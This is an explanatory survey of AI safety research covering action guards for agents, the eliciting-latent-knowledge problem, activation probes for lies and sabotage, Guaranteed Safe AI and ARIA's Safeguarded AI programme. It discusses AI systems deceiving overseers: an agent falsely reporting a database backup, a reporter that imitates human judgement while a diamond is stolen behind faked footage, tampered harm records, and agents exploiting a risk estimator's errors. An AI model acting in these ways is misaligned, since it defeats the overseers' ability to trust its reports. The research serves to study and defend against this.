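*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines the error states by what happens in the world. In its shopping test, an agent must get a cart below $50 before checkout and can remove only a limited number of items. Suppose the cart holds items costing $40, $30, $30 and $5, and two removals are left. Removing the $40 item and a $30 item leaves $35. Removing the $5 item first lowers the total but takes the cart into the unsafe region, because the best the agent can then do is $60.

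Pandya and colleagues' guard, ReGuard, is a language model with 1 billion parameters that receives the agent's text observations and proposed action. During training, a simulator supplies the true outcomes, and the guard learns a value function and a fallback policy from them, as Nakamura and colleagues' filter did. The unsafe region lies in the guard's own activations, so the same guard can protect agents whose weights have not been shared. Pandya and colleagues used one guard for three models.

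They also tested the guard on a simulated car that has to pass obstacles. Here each system controlled the car on its own:

| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with the car's true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's verdict on each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

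A classifier trained only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash intervened too late for any recovery. ReGuard recognised only 56% of the actions after which its recovery attempt failed. In the shopping test, ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, while the small model ReGuard was built from succeeded from five.

The method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and Pandya and colleagues note that many tasks lack one. A new rule also requires new training.

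### What the labels establish

The simulator's label "the car hit an obstacle" records a fact, whereas the labels used to build a polytope record judgements about text, made by a person or by a program trained on people's judgements. For an insult, the judgement and the fact are nearly the same, but for other harms they can differ. Karnik and Bansal's classifier detects offensive language, so it may well fail to flag polite instructions for poisoning someone. Their system also classed as profane, and replaced, a response explaining why one vulgar noun is a milder insult than another.

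False statements are the harder case. Suppose an agent reports that it has backed up a database, and people label such reports as honest or dishonest. If the agent skipped the backup and nobody can tell, people will label the report honest. A boundary fitted to these labels separates reports that look true from reports that look false. Cheng and colleagues assumed that their road-bend characterizer was right about every unlabelled image. Here even the labels are wrong for the false reports that people fail to detect, which are the cases that matter most.

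### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, study this problem using a hypothetical AI system that operates a vault's many devices to protect a diamond. The system contains a predictor that uses the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage looks good.

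Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the footage looks fine although the diamond is gone. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have computed that the camera would stop showing the real room, so the fact missing from the footage should be somewhere in its internal computation.

One remedy is to train a second network, called the reporter, that takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers for simple situations, but at least two reporters fit all of those answers. One is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, and the other is the human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

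| What happens | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | diamond | yes | yes |
| Clumsy theft | empty pedestal | no | no |
| Theft behind a faked image | diamond | no | yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two rows, where the reporters agree. If a case like the third gets in by mistake, a person labels it "yes", and training favours the human simulator. A linear probe is a very small reporter, so the same difficulty applies to a boundary drawn through activations.

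### Proposed answers and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues treat research on this problem as a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other describes a case where it would fail. The case only has to be possible, because they want a method that works however capable the AI becomes. They imagine that the predictor and the person each reason with a network of linked variables, and that these networks may differ. For example, a person has a variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor might have a separate variable for the contents of each point in space.

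| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| People stage thefts that fool other people, and label the results themselves | A reporter that simulates a very thorough person spots every trick a person could invent, but no others |
| AI assistants teach people more science, so that they can label harder cases | Training may discover facts more cheaply than science can explain them, so the predictor stays ahead |
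| People adopt the model of the world that predicts best | That model may have no variable for "diamond" |
| Prefer the simplest reporter | Translation gets more complicated as the predictor grows, but simulating a person does not |
| Prefer the fastest reporter | Simulating a person may be quick enough in all the training cases |
| Penalise reporters that work with many different predictors | A human simulator can check for the expected predictor and talk nonsense with any other |
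| Check that answers are consistent across situations | A reporter can learn to tell consistent false stories |

Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for using late stages of the predictor's computation. This should favour the direct translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a theft occurs, over the human simulator, which seems to need the final footage. But if a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever and decides only later whether to steal it, what a person will believe is settled before the robber decides. In that case the penalty favours the human simulator.

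In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* sorts most of them into families, each with a counterexample. One family relies on continuity. Suppose a thief raises a screen with a fake picture in 1 second, then in half a second, and so on until the screen goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer each time, while the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe" at the first attempt the camera misses. Penalising abrupt changes would catch the human simulator, but the predictor's own representation may also be abrupt. For example, if it stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change with a large effect.

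Another family of proposals rewards a reporter whose answers help a second AI system, on the theory that true answers are more useful than merely plausible ones. This can fail if the reporter hides useful information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

None of this proves that training would produce a human simulator. Networks may learn the direct translator in practice, and according to the report, some researchers expect this. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a method for the worst case exists. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a more experimental approach, training a model under several levels of oversight in the hope that it will extrapolate to an ideal evaluator.

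### New topics and new wording

Experiments can at least test whether a learned boundary follows the intended concept or something that merely accompanied it in training. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained classifiers on activations to recognise harmful requests. Their accuracy was above 98% on data like the training data but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, which the paper attributes to the classifiers learning superficial patterns. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes clearly outperformed a baseline that used only the words in each prompt, when tested on prompts built to defeat keyword matching. They lost much of that lead on an independent set of prompts, where they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

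Probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct show a similar drop. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), a performance score fell from 0.58 on data like the training data to 0.29 on datasets left out of training, and to 0.25 when the training data came from a different kind of task. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes have trouble with long texts and conversations with many turns, which are common for agents.

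The outlook is better when the label records a fact the experimenters control. In *Legible Failures* (2026), each prompt assigns obligations to several parties, so the right answer is known by construction. A probe trained once detected the model's mix-ups better than the model's own confidence did. It kept this lead on all six models when tested on unfamiliar vocabulary, unfamiliar filler text and more distracting material.

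### Probes for lies

Lies come closest to the case of the diamond. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, includes a set of lies that only someone who knows what the model knows can recognise. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that neither a language model that read the transcripts nor a probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions detected these lies, but a probe trained on the benchmark's own labels did. The activations therefore contained the information, but finding it took labelled examples of those lies, which an overseer would not have.

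*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that probes trained on instruction pairs often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, so they may be partly detecting made-up content. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that some probes presented as deception detectors were trained on labels that mark only whether a statement was a lie. These labels leave out the intentions that Ward and colleagues' definition of deception requires.

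Some results favour the direct translator. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one probe for what a model's activations indicate about whether a mathematics problem is solvable, and another for what the model says about it. The two probes pointed in different directions, so in this case what the model knows can be distinguished from what it says. But the experimenters could check which problems were solvable, and nobody can check the third row of the diamond table.

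*Telling FIBS* (2026) trained more complex probes on varied examples and detected sabotage, as well as deception that the model had not put into words. In the earlier comparisons it surveys, probes matched or beat text-only monitors on several tasks, but in one study an auditing agent did no better with access to the activations than without it.

Reading a model's written reasoning is the main alternative to probes, because a person can understand it without labels. But written reasoning shows only the computation that the model writes out as tokens. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

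### Further training

A boundary is also specific to one version of a model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes lost accuracy after fine-tuning (additional training on a narrower dataset). New probes trained on the updated model recovered most of the lost accuracy, because the model still represented the distinction but along a different direction in its activations.

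The size of the problem varies. In the study of distilled models, probes for harmful requests ranked prompts about as well on two successors as on the original model, even though the direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. However, thresholds chosen on one dataset did not work on another, so an operator would have to set them again. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map with an offset, fitted without labels to the old and new models' activations on the same inputs, restored them in all nine cases. Such a repair cannot work if training has removed the information the probes detect, and the same paper describes a form of training after which even newly fitted probes lost accuracy.

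## Guaranteed Safe AI and unsafe states of the modelled world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines unsafe states in a mathematical model of the world. This model stays the same when developers train the network further, whereas they may have to redraw a boundary through the network's activations each time. Under this approach, developers would have to prove that the AI system's effects in the model are acceptable.

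Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because tests can miss serious failures. Experts evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users got round its safety rules within a day. The paper cites bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### The three parts

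A world model describes how the AI system's actions change its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier gives a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof that outsiders can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. In slightly simplified notation:

```
policy         π : past observations and actions -> probabilities of actions
world model    m : (state, action) -> a set of probability distributions
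                                      over (observation, next state)
specification  ψ : (π, m) -> a number from 0 to 1
verifier       V : (π, m) -> computes or estimates ψ(π, m)

the system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in a permitted range
```

For example, ψ might be the probability of reaching an error state within a year, and the permitted range might be anything below one in a million.

The model returns a set of distributions to represent ignorance, and the verifier must allow for the worst of them, as with Baheri and Wei's confidence sets. The model must also cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

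Because ψ depends on the whole policy, it can express requirements that compare runs, such as the purpose condition for the calendar assistant. ψ cannot be an unbounded score such as "as much profit as possible", because Dalrymple and colleagues want a system to be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that nothing pushes it to optimise further.

The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI treats the AI system as a function from past observations to actions, so nobody has to know what its activations mean. Proving something about every possible output of a large network is still very hard, so the verifier may check each output separately. For example, an AI system might write a control program or a treatment plan, and a gate would release it only after the verifier had shown that it meets the specification.

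### Grades for each part

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models by scientists | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
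| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for a few simple properties | Tests with random variations |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using internal states as well |
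| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. For formal proofs, level 9 is enough, because people only have to trust the program that checks the proof, not understand the proof itself. That program can be a few hundred lines long.

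One system can use models at different levels, such as an exact model of its own sensors and a rough model of the people around it. The latent world model that Nakamura and colleagues trained for a robot arm would be at level 1.

### Which variables "harm" needs

One of the paper's eight examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and other biological molecules. It must reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxic chemicals, and accept useful ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give the world model in one line, as the relationship between molecular structures and pathology. Before anyone can write "harm" in such a model, it needs several variables:

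| Variable | Why harm depends on it |
|---|---|
| The ordered sequence | The system accepts or rejects it |
| What the sequence does in a cell | Different sequences can have the same function |
| The organism that will carry it | A gene can be harmless in one organism and dangerous in another |
| Other orders | Harmless pieces can be dangerous together |
| The customer's purpose | A vaccine laboratory and an attacker may want the same sequence |
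| Exposure, immunity and treatment | They determine how many people fall ill |

A narrower specification could avoid most of these variables by forbidding the synthesiser to make any sequence on a fixed list, since the proof would then need only the sequence and the list. Dalrymple and colleagues count synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easy early targets. But the specification would still allow the synthesiser to make a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list, because making it would not count as an error state.

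The customer is the hardest variable to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people as nondeterministic, so the proof has to cover everything a person might do. Akintunde and colleagues' models do the same with an intruder that may turn either way.

Suppose the probability of harm must not exceed 1 in 10,000 per order, and experts put the chance that a sequence is dangerous between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If the model assumes nothing about the customer, the worst case is that the sequence is dangerous and the customer misuses it. The bound is then 1 in 1,000, so the system must refuse. If the model assumes that at most 1 in 100 customers would misuse a dangerous sequence, the bound falls to 1 in 100,000 and the system can accept. The decision then depends on that assumption, which no proof can establish.

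### A bound on harm when the right model is unknown

Several models may fit the evidence but give different estimates of the risk. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out how to bound the probability of harm in that case. Yoshua Bengio also co-authored the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues.

One proposal is to bound the risk of an action using a set of theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If even the most pessimistic theory predicts little harm from the action, the true risk must be low too. But a set of every conceivable theory always includes one that predicts disaster, so the method has to exclude implausible theories without excluding the right one.

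Bayes' rule measures how plausible each theory is given the data. Each theory starts with a prior, the probability assigned to it before any data. Each new observation multiplies this number by the probability of that observation under the theory. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives each theory's posterior.

The method ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. With α = 0.05:

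| Theory | Posterior | Needed to stay | Stays? | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.045 | yes | 1% |
| B | 0.08 | 0.049 | yes | 30% |
| C | 0.02 | 0.050 | no | 95% |

The bound is 30%. A posterior-weighted average over the three theories would give only about 5%, which would be far too low if B were right.

The guarantee works because the data come from the true theory, so its posterior is unlikely to fall very far. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times its prior p. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal of this posterior to the price of a share that does not rise on average. Such a price can grow twentyfold with a probability of at most 1 in 20, since otherwise buying the share would be profitable on average. If α is smaller than δ · p, then

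```
posterior of the true theory >= δ · p > α >= α · (any sum of posteriors)
```

and the method never removes the true theory. The bound therefore holds at every step and for every action, with probability at least 1 − δ overall. If A, B and C each had a prior of 1/3, the guarantee would hold with a probability of about 85%.

This result holds even if the observations are not independent. If they are independent, a simpler method eventually works, which is to use the prediction of the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The theorem does not give the number of observations this takes.

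### What the bound assumes

The method requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above zero. If the right description of a disease is missing from the list, more data cannot add it. A longer list makes such an omission less likely but lowers each theory's prior. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005. At that threshold the method keeps very implausible theories, so it refuses more actions.

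Bengio and colleagues tested this trade-off in a simulated game with 1,024 candidate theories. An agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 steps and tries to earn reward, but if a reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends. They chose this rule to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. With a small α, the gate rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the gate rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the gate did about as well as one that used the weighted average.

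The bound also covers one action at a time, so small risks add up, as they did for the file-system gate. If each action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the probability of an explosion within 25 actions would be 93%.

The method needs exact posteriors, but a real system would estimate them with neural networks, which make errors. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, because an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the estimator underestimates.

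Finally, the data about harm must be correct. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records harm. Both fit the data equally well while the records are accurate, but if someone tampers with the records, the new data favour the second theory. This is the same problem as the diamond and the faked camera image. Bengio and colleagues offer a partial remedy. For a small enough α, their method very probably keeps both theories until the records first fail. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the gate can refuse the action that would cause the first failure.

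### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research, has been putting the proposal into practice since 2024 through a programme first directed by David Dalrymple. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, gives the budget as £59 million. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

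The plan has changed a good deal since then:

| Part | Original plan | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Larger, with a wider range of uses |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit to develop specialised AI | Cancelled; the money went to the tools |
| Applications | Energy networks, clinical trials, telecommunications | Cybersecurity first |

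ARIA funded 22 theory projects to develop the tools, on subjects from Petri nets to the mathematics of probabilistic programs. Nine teams began work on applications in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's announcement *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

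The machine-learning part ended in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded expectations, and that general-purpose models would probably soon acquire the skills that the £18 million was meant to develop.

ARIA then dropped the planned second phase, which was to cover applications to physical systems. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to provide powerful AI than an open chat interface. ARIA's plan depended on the possibility that developers would keep the riskiest models off the open market, and it concluded that they had not. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, became director, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international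 agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software.

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In December it was still accepting proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs. ARIA describes this as a £20 million call for three to six teams, each receiving about £2.5 to £3.5 million. It requires the teams to state their threat model, meaning what an attacker can and cannot do, and a separate team will attack each finished system. The programme ends in late 2027.

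The programme now tests mainly the verifier part of Guaranteed Safe AI. A world model for software can be fairly short, because programming languages already have precise meanings and the threat model supplies much of the rest. Work on the harder case, in which an AI system runs part of a power grid with a proof about the consequences of its actions, has not gone beyond preparatory projects. Ammann wants to return to physical systems as the tools mature.

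### Has the problem only moved into the model?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic objects that the proposal still requires someone to make sure that the model describes the world correctly, which may be as hard as making sure that the AI system is safe.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), whose co-authors include Ammann and Steve Omohundro, argues that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world. Testing, for instance, relies on the belief that the system will meet similar situations in use. A world model makes such beliefs explicit, so a regulator can dispute them. The paper also argues that a world model may be much simpler than the AI system it constrains, as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well, but it acknowledges that this has to be settled case by case.

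Chess is a favourable example because its rules are complete. For the DNA orders, nobody has a short set of rules that determines which sequences make people ill. The reply does show that testing needs assumptions too, but it leaves open whether people can check the proposal's assumptions well enough for a strong guarantee.

Small errors in a model add up, as the risks of single actions do. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a safety proof covering n steps supports only a (1 − ε)^n probability of safety in the real world. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is 37%. They therefore suggest short periods of operation, a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simple backup controller that takes over when the two differ. A self-driving car needs such a backup because switching the controller off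 in traffic would be dangerous.

### Proofs about symbols and the physical world

Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, so it cannot be a proof about the physical world. For example, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their contents. The proofs were correct, but they assumed that memory keeps what a program stores in it.

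Omohundro and Max Tegmark proposed in 2023 to extend the proofs to hardware. Engineers would build simple sensors, memory chips and processors, prove from the laws of physics that they meet their specifications, and combine them into larger systems. Each device would reveal tampering, for instance by erasing its secret keys. The laws of physics are known accurately enough for ordinary machines, and the specification can require the machine to stay within the range where they hold.

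This would remove some false assumptions, including the one that Rowhammer exploits. The assumption that the finished chip matches its design would remain, and only measurement can support it. Dickson's point therefore holds as a statement about logic. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this, since they define the guarantee relative to a world model.

Proofs about models can still be useful in practice. Ammann cites a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by experts. One of the test systems was a crewed helicopter. Bridge engineers also calculate with idealised steel, and their bridges rarely collapse. In both cases, though, people already had a good understanding of the machine or the materials before they relied on the calculations.

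### Biology and society

Dickson also objects that useful models of biology or society are out of reach. Such models would have to predict, for example, whether a new molecule will make people ill, or what will happen after millions of people read a message.

The 2024 paper offers several answers. A model can be incomplete, because it needs only the detail that the specification refers to. It can represent uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. It can also treat people as nondeterministic instead of predicting them. The calculation for the DNA order shows the drawback of these answers, since the system must refuse more orders when the model assumes less about customers.

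The paper also argues that the AI systems people fear most are those that carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate enough models of the world must be possible too. One gap in this argument is that an AI system's own model may be in its activations, where nobody can read it. Another is that an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. For example, predicting the effects of one well-chosen molecule may be feasible long before anyone can predict the effects of all of them.

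ARIA's move to software does not settle the dispute, because ARIA gave the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks as its reasons and did not say that models of physical systems had failed.

### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues saw proving as a major obstacle, since even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour to prove. They proposed training an AI system on existing mathematics and using a proof checker to confirm each step. AI has since advanced quickly at proving theorems. Cade Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article from November 2026, reports that OpenAI's technology solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in less than a week. Companies now apply similar methods to software, including the start-up &Truth, whose co-founder Clark Barrett also worked on Reluplex and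 the 2024 paper. Experts need years to verify an application by hand, and &Truth and its competitors are building systems that could do it in hours or days.

A proof checker also gives better feedback than a set of tests. A program can pass a hundred tests by handling only those cases, but a proof has to cover all cases. Dalrymple therefore expects cheating to be much harder for AI systems in this kind of training. The check does not become less reliable as AI systems get stronger, because the checker stays small and does not depend on how the AI system found the proof.

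The checker cannot test whether the theorem is the right one. Language models wrote the proofs about PocketFlow's dispatcher, and the checker accepted all of them, including the one with a clause that restricted nothing. Metz notes that someone has to specify how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it, and that designers cannot anticipate everything real users will do.

How much work remains depends on the task. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system translates a program from C to Rust. Faster proving helps directly here, because the new program must do the same thing as the old one, which therefore serves as most of the specification. Any mistake in the old program's logic carries over unless someone specifies the correct behaviour. For the DNA orders, a fast prover could show that every accepted sequence stays below the risk limit in the model. If the model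 leaves out the organism that will carry the sequence, the proof is still valid, and more proving would not reveal the omission. Finding it takes experiments or an expert who notices it.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help with the other parts too, by drafting models, criticising specifications and producing cases where two versions of a specification disagree. But if the same kind of AI system writes the specification and the proof, the same misunderstanding may appear in both, and the checker will accept the result.

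Ammann similarly concludes that as automated proving expands, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to read these with the most care. The programme therefore funds tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. It also funds research on how the people affected by a system can agree on acceptable risks. For the DNA orders, someone has to choose the limit of 1 in 10,000, because a proof that uses this limit cannot justify it.
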